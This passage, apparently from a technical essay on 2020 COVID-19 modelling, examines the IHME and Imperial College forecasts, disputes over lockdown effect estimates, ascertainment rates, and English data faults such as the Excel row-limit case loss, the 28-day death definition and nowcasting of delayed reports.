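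Theo Vos of IHME replied in KQED's report that the institute was becoming more confident that places abroad were a good guide to the shape of the curve. By 5 April it had added seven regions of Italy and Spain. Deaths there had peaked sooner after restrictions than in Wuhan, so the forecast peaks for several states moved earlier. In IHME's press release of 17 April, Murray responded to critics who found the forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic. He said that a forecast is only as accurate as its data, and that IHME revised its forecasts as new data arrived.

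IHME said in every release that deaths would be higher if states relaxed their restrictions, and many did so in May. But New York passed IHME's forecast total by 20 April with its restrictions still in force. The 2 April forecast had fitted the rise there well, so the problem was not only new data but also the team's choice of a curve that could not fall slowly.

IHME's forecasting team tried to fix this in April. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) describes how, in places with at least 18 days of data, the team replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves, spaced two days apart from 12 days before the estimated peak to 12 days after it. The sum can have a flat top or a lopsided shape, but its tail is still that of a bell curve, at most 12 days later than before, so it cannot follow an epidemic that declines for months. The team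 also used hospital admissions to predict the next eight days of deaths and fitted the curve to these predictions as if they were data. This gave earlier warning of a turning point, but a change in whom doctors admitted could now distort the forecasts of both deaths and beds.

### The transmission model of May 2020

At the start of May, IHME forecast 72,433 American deaths by 4 August. GeekWire noted that Johns Hopkins had already counted more than 68,000. The forecast therefore implied about 4,400 more deaths in three months, fewer than the country had reported in two days at the mid-April peak.

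On 4 May IHME replaced the earlier model with a hybrid. It now used the death curve to estimate past infections and an SEIR compartmental model to project the epidemic forward, with transmission depending on mobility, population density, testing and temperature. According to IHME's press release of 4 May 2020, the forecast for 4 August rose to 134,475 deaths, with an interval of 95,092 to 242,890. The country passed 150,000 reported deaths before the end of July, above the central forecast but well inside the interval. The new forecast for New York was 32,132 deaths, about twice that of 2 April.

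After the change, the model no longer forced the curve of deaths to be symmetrical. Forecast deaths could now level off, fall slowly or rise again when people went out more. WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington's Institute* (2020), a reprint of IHME's update, attributes part of the increase to longer peaks and slower declines. Updated death data accounted for some of the rest.

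The major revision did not fix the short-term intervals, which became narrow again. Marchant and colleagues found that its forecast intervals for 4 May, made three days earlier, contained the outcome in 23% of states and were too high in 71%. In New York, 47% of daily deaths fell outside the intervals published from 4 May on. State forecasts also remained unstable. Georgia's fell from 4,913 deaths to 3,596 in six days, according to IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up*.

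A transmission model also does not by itself correct the number of admissions per death or the share of patients on ventilators, which had caused most of the error in New York's bed forecast. In *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models*, Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan (2024) tested IHME's and other hospital forecasts for the winter of 2020–21 and found that typical errors in the size of the peak were still around 50%.

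## Imperial College's estimates of infections from deaths in eleven European countries

A team at Imperial College London, which included Neil Ferguson of Report 9, used deaths to estimate how many people had caught the virus and what had slowed its spread, whereas IHME's first model forecast deaths without estimating infections. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) fitted one model to daily deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. They estimated that 12 to 15 million people had caught the virus and that lockdowns had cut R by 81%.

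Case counts were a poor basis for these estimates because countries kept changing whom they tested. Flaxman and colleagues considered deaths far more reliable, but thought countries had probably missed some early deaths, reported others late, and differed in whether they counted deaths outside hospital.

### From infections to deaths

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, set out the equations in April. New infections follow the renewal equation, with a correction for people who have already had the virus:

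I(t) = [1 − C(t)/N] × R(t) × Σ w(s) I(t − s)

C(t) is the number of people infected before day t, N is the population, and w(s) is the distribution of the generation time, with a mean of 6.5 days. Suppose, for simplicity, that people pass on the virus only five, six or seven days after catching it, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If 120 people caught it five days ago, 110 six days ago and 100 seven days ago, the weighted sum is 36 + 44 + 30 = 110. If almost nobody is immune, 330 people catch the virus today when R is 3, and 77 when R is 0.7.

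Expected deaths are past infections multiplied by the infection fatality ratio F and spread over the time from infection to death:

D(t) = F × Σ π(s) I(t − s)

Here π(s) is the probability that a fatal infection causes death s days after it begins. The team assumed an average of 5.1 days from infection to symptoms and 17.8 days from symptoms to death, or 22.9 days in all. They took fatality ratios from a study of Chinese data and adjusted them for each country's age structure and contact patterns.

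The third equation sets R:

R(t) = R0 × exp(−Σ αₖxₖ(t) − βx_last(t))

Each xₖ is 0 before a measure begins and 1 afterwards. The measures are school closures, isolation of people who are ill, bans on public events, advice to keep apart, and lockdown. A sixth term switches from 0 to 1 when the first of them begins. An α of 0.69 halves R. Every country has its own R0 but shares the same α values, so a ban on public events has the same relative effect in Norway as in Italy. The exception is β, an extra effect of the last measure introduced, which differs by country. The last measure was lockdown everywhere except Sweden.

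In the model, R can change only on the day a measure begins. If people start staying at home voluntarily a week before a lockdown, the model has to attribute the effect to one of the listed measures.

The program calculates forwards from infections to deaths, although the team described the method as calculating backwards from deaths. For each trial set of parameter values, it calculates infections and then deaths, and compares the calculated deaths with reported deaths using a negative binomial likelihood. A form of Markov chain Monte Carlo then finds the range of parameter values that fit.

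If a country records 90 deaths on 20 March and F is 0.9%, those deaths imply 90/0.009 = 10,000 infections. If infections had been steady, 10,000 people a day were catching the virus about 23 days earlier, in late February. If infections were growing at a rate of 0.2 a day, recent infections far outnumbered older ones, so people who died unusually quickly make up much of the day's total. With the team's delay distribution, infections then reached 10,000 a day only about 17 days before the deaths, on 3 March. If growth continued at that rate, about 310,000 people caught the virus on 20 March itself. The deaths reported that day show very little about whether growth did continue, and Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that their method can fully identify trends only up to two or three weeks before the latest data.

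### The estimates and the antibody surveys

Flaxman and colleagues estimated that R averaged 3.8 before any measures and 0.66 by 4 May, when it was below 1 in all 11 countries. The table gives the share of each population that had caught the virus by then.

| Country | Infected by 4 May 2020 | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 8% | 6.1% to 11% |
| Spain | 5.5% | 4.4% to 7.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.1% | 4.0% to 6.5% |
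| Italy | 4.6% | 3.6% to 5.8% |
| Sweden | 3.7% | 2.8% to 5.1% |
| France | 3.4% | 2.7% to 4.3% |
| Switzerland | 1.9% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Denmark | 1.0% | 0.81% to 1.4% |
| Germany | 0.85% | 0.66% to 1.1% |
| Austria | 0.76% | 0.59% to 0.98% |
| Norway | 0.46% | 0.34% to 0.61% |

The team reported that a large antibody survey in Spain agreed very closely with their estimate, as did small surveys in Austria and Denmark. The Austrian comparison is doubtful because that survey's title gives a maximum of 0.15% of the population infected, a fifth of the model's figure. The survey presumably counted people infected at the time, not everyone infected so far.

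Agreement between a survey and the estimated number of infections mainly supports the fatality ratio. The 11 countries had reported 128,928 deaths, which is 0.95% of the estimated 13.5 million infections and close to the 0.9% in Report 9. The estimated total is therefore little more than deaths divided by an assumed ratio, and a model with very different values of R over time would give nearly the same one.

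### Errors in the fatality ratio and in the delay

If the true fatality ratio is half the assumed one, the same deaths imply twice as many infections. R barely changes, because doubling every I(t) doubles both sides of the renewal equation. It changes only through the correction for immunity, which is small when 4% or 8% of people have had the virus. If a country records only four in five deaths, the estimate of infections is 20% too low. In their April version, the team allowed each country's ratio a standard deviation of 10%, which alone would produce intervals nearly as wide as those in the table.

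Assuming the wrong delay between infection and death shifts the estimated epidemic in time. Suppose deaths peak at 900 a day on 10 April and, for simplicity, everyone who dies does so the same number of days after infection.

| Fatality ratio | Days from infection to death | Infections on the peak day | Date of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 23 | 100,000 | 18 March |
| 0.45% | 23 | 200,000 | 18 March |
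| 0.9% | 20 | 100,000 | 21 March |
| 0.9% | 26 | 100,000 | 15 March |

If this country locked down on 20 March, the 20-day delay puts the peak of infections one day after the lockdown, and the 26-day delay puts it five days before. Both delays are realistic. The British hospital records that Pellis and colleagues analysed imply about 20 days from infection to death. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) used a distribution with a mean of 26 days, based on more than 24,000 deaths in several countries.

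The Imperial model allows R to change only on the listed days. An error in the delay therefore alters the size of the estimated effects or attributes one measure's effect to another, rather than shifting the date when R changes.

### The effect credited to lockdown

The estimated 81% reduction (75% to 87%) would by itself take R from 3.8 to 0.72, which leaves almost none of the fall in R to attribute to the other measures. Flaxman and colleagues said they could not separate the effects of those measures because governments had introduced them within days of each other. Some readers took this to mean that the other measures had failed. A blog post, *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), lists as one of the study's points that school closures did little to stop the spread.

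The prior may have encouraged the lopsided result. The team chose it so that each measure had roughly even odds of helping and every overall reduction in R was about equally likely. But most of its weight lies close to zero, with a long tail, so for a given overall reduction it favours one large effect and several tiny ones over an even split. When the data on deaths are not enough to separate the effects of measures introduced a few days apart, the prior pushes the model towards attributing the reduction to just one of them.

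Sweden never ordered a lockdown, yet its deaths imply that R fell below 1 there too. Researchers in Sweden reran the published code and found that it attributed a 71% cut in R to the ban on public events in Sweden, but a cut of less than 2% to the same measure in the other ten countries. The model could produce such different estimates only because β gives a country's last measure an extra effect of its own. Without β, the model no longer fitted the Swedish deaths. When the researchers made a different Swedish measure the last one, the model attributed most of the reduction in R to that measure.

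The order of the measures was debatable. Early versions of the model dated Sweden's ban on gatherings to 12 March, when the limit became 500 people, and later versions dated it to 29 March, when the limit became 50. The researchers accepted that the measures together had slowed the virus, but concluded that the effect of any single measure, including lockdown, could not be determined from the deaths.

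Flaxman and colleagues had let the effect of lockdown vary fully independently between countries and found that it stayed large in all of them. This result does not answer the objection, because R could still change only on the listed dates and lockdown still came last.

In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, a commentary on the study, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) objected that R falls during any epidemic as fewer people remain susceptible. That is true, but with 4% of people infected, this effect would lower R only from 3.8 to about 3.65.

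### Three models fitted to the same deaths

Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, made a more serious challenge. (Several of them had also tested IHME's forecasts for New York.) They compared the model above with another that the Imperial team had built for the United States. In the American model R depends on mobility, measured by how often people's phones show them visiting shops, workplaces and stations, plus a term that can drift from week to week. R can therefore fall before a lockdown. Both models matched the deaths about equally well to the eye, but they disagreed about R when the lockdowns began:

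| Country | R the day before lockdown, original model | R at lockdown, mobility model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 4.30 | 4.83 (3.47 to 6.45) |
| Spain | 4.29 | 1.78 (1.22 to 2.42) |
| France | 4.06 | 1.69 (1.16 to 2.39) |
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 1.11 (0.75 to 1.60) |
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.58 (0.28 to 1.05) |
| Italy | 2.90 | 1.30 (0.86 to 1.76) |

In the mobility model, R was already below 1 when lockdown began in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more. This model also scored better on measures of fit that penalize extra parameters (5,627 against 5,657 on one measure, where lower is better). Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were grossly exaggerated. They accused the Imperial team of selective reporting, because it had both models and published only the one more favourable to lockdown.

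After the Imperial team suggested combining mobility and lockdown in one model, Chin and colleagues built a third version with mobility and all the measures. With data to 5 May, the 95% interval for lockdown's coefficient ran from −0.23 to 4.25. They correctly called this not statistically significant, but the upper limit corresponds to a 97% cut in R, so the estimate is too uncertain to show whether lockdown worked. With data to 12 July, the interval was 0.23 to 1.43, or a cut of roughly 11% to 61% on top of whatever lockdown did by reducing movement. Chin and colleagues advised against drawing conclusions from this model because the measures also affect mobility, but the later result hardly supports their claim that lockdown brought little or no benefit.

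Their case that R fell early is stronger, and other work supports it. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, used a smooth curve instead of steps to reconstruct infections from British deaths, and found that fatal infections were probably declining before the lockdown of 24 March. He got the same result when he refitted the Imperial model to England with a smooth R. Wood and colleagues later extended the reconstruction to ten countries. They found that R had dropped sharply before every first lockdown and was still well above 1 only in Belgium, which matches the outlying row in the table above.

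They also explained why assuming a constant R after lockdown distorts the result. Infections among people confined at home fall quickly, while key workers go on infecting each other and make up a growing share of the total. The average R should therefore dip and then recover. A model with a single R after lockdown cannot reproduce this, and fitting it to the later deaths can distort its estimates for the days before lockdown.

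In the published discussion of the 2025 paper, Wyse, Temfack and colleagues (2025) asked whether fitting a smooth curve would blunt an abrupt change in R, making a sudden fall at lockdown look like a gradual one that started earlier. Another contributor objected that daily deaths alone cannot establish when infections peaked. Wood had tested his method on simulated epidemics that collapsed at lockdown and found the timing robust. REACT-2, a random survey of England, provides evidence that does not depend on deaths. People with antibodies reported when their symptoms had begun, and the resulting curve peaked slightly earlier than the one from deaths. Some of them probably reported the symptoms of a cold by mistake, but Wood and colleagues calculate that such errors are too few to explain the decline before lockdown.

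Flaxman strongly doubts the claim that lockdowns had no effect, according to *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?*, whose author agrees with him. But rejecting that claim does not show that the 81% estimate is correct. Flaxman and three other members of the team later worked on *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, a study of Europe's second wave with 17 sensitivity analyses. The study states that estimates highly sensitive to modelling assumptions should not guide policy.

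### Which conclusions survive a change of model

The estimated share of people infected still holds, because it depends on deaths and the fatality ratio and very little on how R changes. The finding that R was below 1 by early May also holds. Other teams got similar values of R from different data. For France, hospital records gave 0.67, compared with 0.68 from the Imperial model. For Germany, reported cases gave 0.76, compared with 0.71 from the Imperial model.

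The 81% figure measures the fall in R over a few weeks in March, and the Imperial model assigned nearly all of that fall to the last measure. Part of it probably came from earlier measures and from people acting on their own, so the 81% is not a reliable estimate of the last measure's effect. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* found the same problem in American data, where methods without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of government measures because people were changing their behaviour at the same time.

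The study's best-known estimate, 3.1 million deaths averted, is even weaker evidence about the effect of lockdown. It compares the fitted epidemic with one in which R stays at its starting value and people carry on as normal. Almost everyone would then catch the virus, and a fatality ratio of 0.95% in a population of 375 million gives about 3.6 million deaths, so the estimate follows from the fatality ratio and a high R0. Flaxman and colleagues called the comparison illustrative and said that people would have changed their behaviour anyway. They also attributed the averted deaths to all the measures together, although Chin and colleagues say they attributed them to lockdown alone. The Belgian government nevertheless cited the study in court as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives, according to *The coronavirus response*.

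For a hospital planner, the dispute matters most when restrictions end. Suppose Britain had lifted its lockdown but kept its other measures, and R had returned to its value just before lockdown. Models that fit the same deaths put that value at either 3.39 or 1.11. With a generation time of 6.5 days, an R of 3.39 would multiply daily infections by about 50 in three weeks, while an R of 1.11 would multiply them by 1.4.

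### Estimating the ascertainment rate from deaths

Researchers can also use deaths to estimate how many cases a country is missing. In *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections*, Russell, Golding and colleagues assumed that 1.4% of people with symptoms die. If a much larger share of a country's reported cases die, the country must be missing many of the milder ones.

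The calculation has to allow for recent patients who may still die. Suppose a country has reported 20,000 cases and 800 deaths, but only 8,000 of the cases are old enough for the outcome to be known. The crude fatality ratio is 4%, while the ratio adjusted for delay is 800/8,000 = 10%. Dividing 1.4% by 10% gives an estimate that 14% of cases with symptoms were reported. The crude ratio would have given 35%. Russell and colleagues assumed that half of all infections cause no symptoms, so in this example about 7% of infections appear in the count. They repeated the calculation for every day and fitted a smooth curve to the results, which let the rate change over time.

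They estimated that European countries detected between 4.8% (France) and 86% (Cyprus) of cases with symptoms in March 2020. The UK carried out 80 tests for each new case during two weeks of that month, against a European average of 27, yet it detected only 3% to 10% of cases with symptoms. In many countries the detection rate dropped as the first wave peaked and recovered afterwards, so reported cases rose and then fell more slowly than actual cases. When France's reported cases peaked at 7,578 a day, the estimated number of new cases with symptoms was 134,594.

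All but one of the antibody surveys that Russell and colleagues checked fell inside their 95% intervals; Denmark's found more infections than they had estimated. The test was not very demanding, because some of the intervals were wide. For Belgium in early June, they estimated that 13% of the population had been infected (5.6% to 24%). Agreement between this method and the Imperial model adds little evidence for either, since both rely on deaths and take their fatality ratios from the same study of China.

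The method fails worst when a country misses deaths as well as cases. If half the deaths go unrecorded, the fatality ratio among reported cases halves and the estimated ascertainment rate doubles, so poor death records make testing look excellent. For Peru's peak in June 2020, the method estimated exactly as many cases with symptoms as the country had confirmed, which would mean that testing had missed none of them. Russell and colleagues note that, even excluding the deaths it attributed to COVID-19, Peru had more deaths than normal that spring.

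A change in who catches the virus causes a similar error. The main results assume the same 1.4% risk of death for every country and month, although the risk rises steeply with age. If infections shift towards younger people, fewer of the reported cases die, and the estimated ascertainment rate rises even if testing has not improved. A planner who divides reported cases by that rate will underestimate how many people are infected.

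## England, 2020: missing cases, redefined deaths and late reports

Public Health England (PHE), the agency that compiled England's daily counts, removed 5,377 people from its COVID-19 death total in August 2020. Weeks later it lost 15,841 positive tests in a file transfer. Its newest figures were also too low all year because reports took days or weeks to arrive. These faults changed the running totals by at most 13%, but they changed the most recent counts, which forecasts mainly depend on, by nearly half or more.

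### A spreadsheet that ran out of rows

Laboratories sent their results to PHE as text files, which PHE loaded into Excel templates before transferring them to its central system. According to The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases*, the templates used the old XLS file format, which holds only about 65,000 rows. Each case filled dozens of rows, so a template held about 1,400 cases, and the transfer dropped any beyond that. The newer Excel format holds more than a million rows.

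Staff found the fault overnight on Friday 2 October. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) put the loss at 15,841 cases due for publication between 25 September and 2 October, 11,968 of them in the last three days. The loss averaged about 775 cases a day over the first five days and 4,000 a day over the last three. Cases beyond the row limit were left out, so the share missing grew as more people tested positive. Fetzer and Graeber's *Does contact tracing work?* (2020) reports that England published an average of 4,853 cases a day in the week before the discovery. If the number published on each of the last three days was close to that average, about 45% of the cases due on those days were missing.

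PHE then added the lost cases to the figures for 3 and 4 October. The last column of the table shows them under roughly the dates they belonged to.

| Dates in 2020 | Published cases per day, England | With the lost cases restored |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September to 2 October | 4,853 | about 7,000 |
| 3 and 4 October | 15,788 (10,436 and 21,140) | about 7,900 |
| 5 to 11 October | 11,814 | 11,814 |

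A modeller who dropped the two odd days and compared the weeks on either side would still have overestimated growth. The published averages give a growth rate of 0.10 a day and a doubling time of seven days, compared with 0.06 a day and 12 days once the missing cases are restored. With a generation time of five days, the formula R = exp(rT) gives 1.64 for the published series and 1.34 for the restored one. Over two weeks, cases would multiply by 4.0 at the first growth rate and by 2.3 at the second.

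The official dashboard carried a warning that the counts for 3 and 4 October were "artificially high", Citi Newsroom reported. The spike does not appear in the series by date of swab, because PHE could assign each missing case to the day the swab was taken. Anyone who fits a model to that series today will see no sign of the error, which remains only in the versions of the data published during those eight days.

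In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, Health Secretary Hancock told Parliament that the Chief Medical Officer's assessment of the epidemic had not substantially changed. This is believable because officials also had the Office for National Statistics' infection survey and hospital admissions data. The fault affected only tests from community sites, so the admissions data were sound, and bed forecasts based on them alone would not have been affected.

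### Late warnings to contacts

The lost cases also did not reach NHS Test and Trace, the service that phoned infected people and asked whom they had met. The patients got their results on time, but tracers reached an estimated 48,000 of their contacts late.

Fetzer and Graeber used the error to measure the effect of contact tracing. By chance, it delayed the referral of a larger share of cases in some of England's 315 local districts than in others. They worked out each district's late referrals from successive versions of the public data, then compared how its epidemic developed. Districts with more late referrals went on to have more cases and deaths. Scaled up to the whole country, this meant between 126,836 and 185,188 extra cases and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths. At the lower end, the error would account for 22.5% of all cases in the following weeks. Fetzer and Graeber advised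 against taking these totals literally, because infections spill over between districts and grow non-linearly. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), instead reports that timely tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks.

Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed the affected people individually. They linked 15,285 delayed cases to their contacts and their contacts' contacts, and compared the delayed cases with 43,742 cases from the same days that had been processed normally.

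| | Delayed | Not delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from test to completed tracing | 6 days | 3 days |
| Contacts successfully traced | 51% | 58% |
| Contacts who became cases | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Contacts' own contacts outside the household who became cases | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Contacts' own contacts admitted to hospital | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Any harm from late warnings should appear in the fourth row, since contacts who don't know they were exposed keep meeting people. The rate there was higher, but the group contained only 1,388 people, so the excess is about 28 cases. The team found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

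I find the larger estimate hard to believe. Of the delayed patients' reported contacts, 2,702 became cases, so 126,836 extra cases would be 47 for each of them. With an R of 1.34 and five-day generations, one extra infection leads to about 20 in total within a month. Each infected contact would therefore have had to infect more than two additional people because a warning came three days late, when the average infected person infected 1.34 people altogether. Contacts whom patients never named cannot explain the difference, because tracers would not have reached them even without the delay. Findlater and colleagues suggest another explanation, that cases were already rising faster in some regions than in others. Johns Hopkins NCRC's *Does contact tracing work?*, a review of the working paper, also said there might be unmeasured regional differences, though it credited the economists with looking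 for them carefully.

The direct study has weaknesses too. Tracers reached only about half of the contacts in either group, some people belonged to both transmission chains, and deaths were so rare that the study could have missed a modest increase. Several of its authors worked for the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which took over from PHE. Still, it compares people known to be affected with people known not to be, whereas the economists used swab dates to approximate which cases were affected. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, found one natural experiment on the tracing failure, rated it high quality and judged that it did not suggest an effect.

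### Deaths within 28 days

Until August 2020, PHE counted the death of anyone in England who had ever tested positive as a COVID-19 death, regardless of the cause or how long ago the test was. Officials had chosen this rule in April to avoid missing deaths, according to UKHSA's *Behind the headlines* (2020). Scotland counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. After researchers at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine pointed out the flaw in PHE's rule, ministers ordered an urgent review, and on 12 August all four UK nations adopted the 28-day limit. The researchers had asked for 21 days, according to the UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths*.

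The UK total fell overnight from 46,706 to 41,329, as Lintern (2020), in *Coronavirus*, reported. For England, Heneghan and Oke (2020), in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*, compared the two counts:

| England | Anyone who ever tested positive | Within 28 days of a test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths to 12 August | 42,072 | 36,695 | −13% |
| Deaths in July | 2,086 | 574 | −72% |
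| Deaths reported on 11 August | 100 | 11 | −89% |
| Deaths reported on 12 August | 72 | 15 | −79% |

The recent figures changed most because the old rule counted the death of anyone who had ever tested positive, whatever the cause, and the number of such people kept growing. Suppose 200,000 people have tested positive and survived, and 5% of them would die of something else in any given year, since many are old and frail. The old rule would then add about 27 unrelated deaths a day. That is about 3% of the April peak of 975 deaths a day, but when the virus is killing ten people a day, it is 27 of the 37 recorded deaths.

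The July figures average 67 deaths a day under the old definition and 19 under the new one. At an infection fatality ratio of 0.9%, a model that works back from deaths would estimate about 7,500 new infections a day from the old count and about 2,100 from the new one. Deaths also fell at different rates between the April peak and the middle of July, halving every 26 days under the old definition and every 17 under the new one.

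The old total had not been too high. UKHSA points out that more people had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates than appeared in the daily count, because some had never been tested. The daily count missed COVID-19 deaths in the spring and added unrelated deaths in the summer, so a reader who compared only its total with the certificates would have been reassured that it was conservative.

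The 28-day limit creates the opposite error by excluding some deaths from COVID-19. PHE's review found that 88% of the deaths it had recorded came within 28 days of a test. Of the deaths that the limit excluded, 54% had COVID-19 on the certificate. A second measure, published weekly, includes most of these. It counts deaths within 60 days of a test, plus any later ones with COVID-19 on the certificate, and its total was only 1,668 lower than the old one. A modeller fitting the 28-day series needs to cut off the assumed delay from infection to death to match the limit. Even then, if better treatment keeps dying patients alive for longer, more of them die after the limit, and recorded deaths fall although just as many people die.

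### The reporting triangle

Deaths in England peaked on 9 April 2020, but reports of deaths peaked on 22 April. Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues (2022) show in *Nowcasting COVID-19 deaths in England by age and region* that this delay made the newest counts too low. In the data available on 29 June, the count was between 50 and 100 deaths for each day of the week up to 25 June, but only 12, 9 and 0 for 27, 28 and 29 June. A modeller who took these counts as complete would have concluded that the epidemic had just ended.

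Nowcasting estimates what those last counts will become. It starts from a reporting triangle, a table with one row for each day of death and one column for each day of delay. In the invented example below, it is Friday evening, and all reports arrive within four days. In earlier weeks, 10% of a day's deaths were usually known after one day, 40% after two and 75% after three.

| Day of death | Known after 1 day | After 2 days | After 3 days | After 4 days | Estimated final count |
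|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 63 | 236 | 455 | 600 | 600 |
| Tuesday | 58 | 219 | 420 | – | 420 / 0.75 = 560 |
| Wednesday | 47 | 200 | – | – | 200 / 0.40 = 500 |
| Thursday | 54 | – | – | – | 54 / 0.10 = 540 |

The latest counts, read down the diagonal, are 600, 420, 200 and 54, which looks like a collapse. The estimates are almost flat.

To fill in such a table, a modeller needs every day's file, not just the latest. From April 2020 to July 2022, NHS England published a daily file of newly reported hospital deaths, grouped by date of death, according to *Correcting delayed reporting of COVID-19 using the generalized-Dirichlet-multinomial method*. *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay* reports that researchers had to archive the Swedish health agency's daily snapshots.

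Dividing by the usual share gives a single number, which can be wrong for two reasons. The first is chance. If each death independently has a 40% probability of being known after two days, the estimate of 500 for Wednesday has a standard error of about 27. The same kind of calculation gives a standard error of about 70 for Thursday's estimate of 540. The second is that the usual share may not apply this week. If only 30% of Wednesday's deaths are known after two days, perhaps because of a public holiday, the 200 reports mean 667 deaths. The estimate is then too low by 167, about six times its standard error, and the simple method has no way to detect this.

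In a real example from Seaman and colleagues, nine deaths on 27 June among people aged 75 or over had been reported two days later. About 60% of reports for that age group arrived within two days, so the estimated total is 9/0.60 = 15. They object that this method ignores the counts on neighbouring days and any changes in the reporting delay. It also fails when no reports have arrived, as for 29 June, because the estimate is then always zero.

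### Letting the delays change

Stoner, Economou and Halliday (2020), in *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases*, separate four things an analyst has to estimate: the trend in deaths, the daily scatter around it, regular patterns in reporting such as fewer reports at weekends, and irregular ones. In their example from the East of England, the first day of reports for 2 May and for 4 May showed about the same number of deaths. Far more people had died on 2 May, but an analyst could not have known that from those first reports.

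Their Bayesian model has one part for deaths and another for reports. In the first part, expected deaths follow a smooth curve over time, so the model can use earlier days to estimate deaths on a day with no reports yet. Actual deaths vary around that curve according to a negative binomial distribution. The second part divides each day's deaths among the possible reporting delays, with probabilities that can vary from day to day. Fitting both parts together gives a range of possible final counts for each day, which is wider for more recent days.

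Seaman and colleagues built on this model and described delays through the chance that a death not yet reported will be reported today. If q(d) is the share known after d days, that chance is

v(d) = [q(d) − q(d − 1)] / [1 − q(d − 1)].

In the triangle above, v(2) = (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90, or one third. The model multiplies the corresponding odds by a factor for the day of the week, and the factors for Sunday and Monday can drift over time. For people aged 75 or over, both drifted a long way. The odds of a report on a Sunday fell from about 0.6 times those on a Saturday in late March to about 0.12 times by the end of June.

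Suppose 500 people die on a Friday and the one-third chance applies to Saturdays. By Sunday evening in late March, about 154 deaths would be known, and dividing by the usual 40% gives an estimate of 385. In late June only 76 would be known, giving an estimate of 190. By the summer, a modeller who had estimated the delays only once, in the spring, would have reported a sharp drop in deaths every weekend.

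The model also allows for single days of abnormal reporting, such as Tuesday 26 May, when unusually few reports came in. If today's reports cover surprisingly few of the people who died two to seven days ago, they probably also cover few of those who died yesterday, so the model raises its estimate for yesterday. Without such allowances, a model treats irregular reporting as variation in deaths and produces needlessly wide intervals. The output can also give the probability that deaths have been rising, which officials ask about more often than the number of deaths on a particular day.

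Stoner and colleagues tested their version on English hospital deaths by repeatedly nowcasting from the data available on past dates. It was more accurate, less biased and more precise than two other methods. One of these re-estimates the delays from a moving window of recent weeks, which captures gradual changes. But a long window averages over brief changes, and these were common in English reporting. The result is encouraging, though the team chose both the test and the methods for comparison.

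All these methods learn the delays from past reports, so they fail when reporting suddenly changes in a new way. For example, a nowcast of cases made on 2 October 2020 would have scaled up the incomplete counts by the usual factor. Its estimate would have been far too low, and its interval would not have allowed for the tests lost in September because a spreadsheet was full. The underlying problem is identifiability. Few reports for yesterday can mean few deaths or slow reporting, and a model can distinguish the two only by using past delays and assuming a smooth trend. If the trend turns sharply in the same week that reporting slows, the estimate can be badly wrong. A nowcast also cannot recover deaths that are never reported.

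Combining sources with different reporting delays also causes problems. In Sweden, reports of deaths in hospitals and in elderly care had different delays, so the nowcast needed a correction for the mixture. It also counted delays in working days because very few reports came in at weekends.

Researchers are still looking for more flexible methods. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) describes the aim as using historical data and information about each event to learn when events occur and how they are reported. Information about each death could help in Sweden, where the setting of a death predicts how late it is reported. It would not have helped with the spreadsheet error, because no earlier week contained anything similar.

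### R from cases, admissions and deaths

Late reports also distort estimates of R. *Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates* (2025) tested this on simulated epidemics, one with a rapid resurgence and one that came gradually under control. Because today's reports include people infected some time ago, the reports can outnumber today's infections when an epidemic is shrinking, and the estimate of R can be too high. Building the delays into the model reduced both overestimates and underestimates.

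Even with delays in the model, the choice of data series affected estimates of R in England. For much of the summer, Sherratt and colleagues' estimate from cases was 14% higher than their estimate from deaths. If their death series had used the old definition instead of the 28-day one, deaths would have declined more slowly. That would have raised the estimate from deaths by about 5% (assuming their generation time of 3.6 days) and closed a third of the gap only because of how deaths were counted.

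R was 0.80 when estimated from admissions on 27 June and 0.99 when estimated from cases on 30 June. Assuming the same generation time, planners using the lower estimate would have expected infections to fall by 58% in two weeks, while those using the higher one would have expected almost no change. Admissions kept falling through the summer, while positive tests more than tripled between 30 June and 1 September.

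Extra local testing caused some of the movement in the case-based estimates of R. In the Midlands and in the North East and Yorkshire, R from cases crossed its median ten times between spring and late August, compared with an average of six in the other regions. Those two regions had local outbreaks, including in Leicester, Bradford and a factory in Luton. Officials responded with extra testing, which pushes the estimate up for a week or two.

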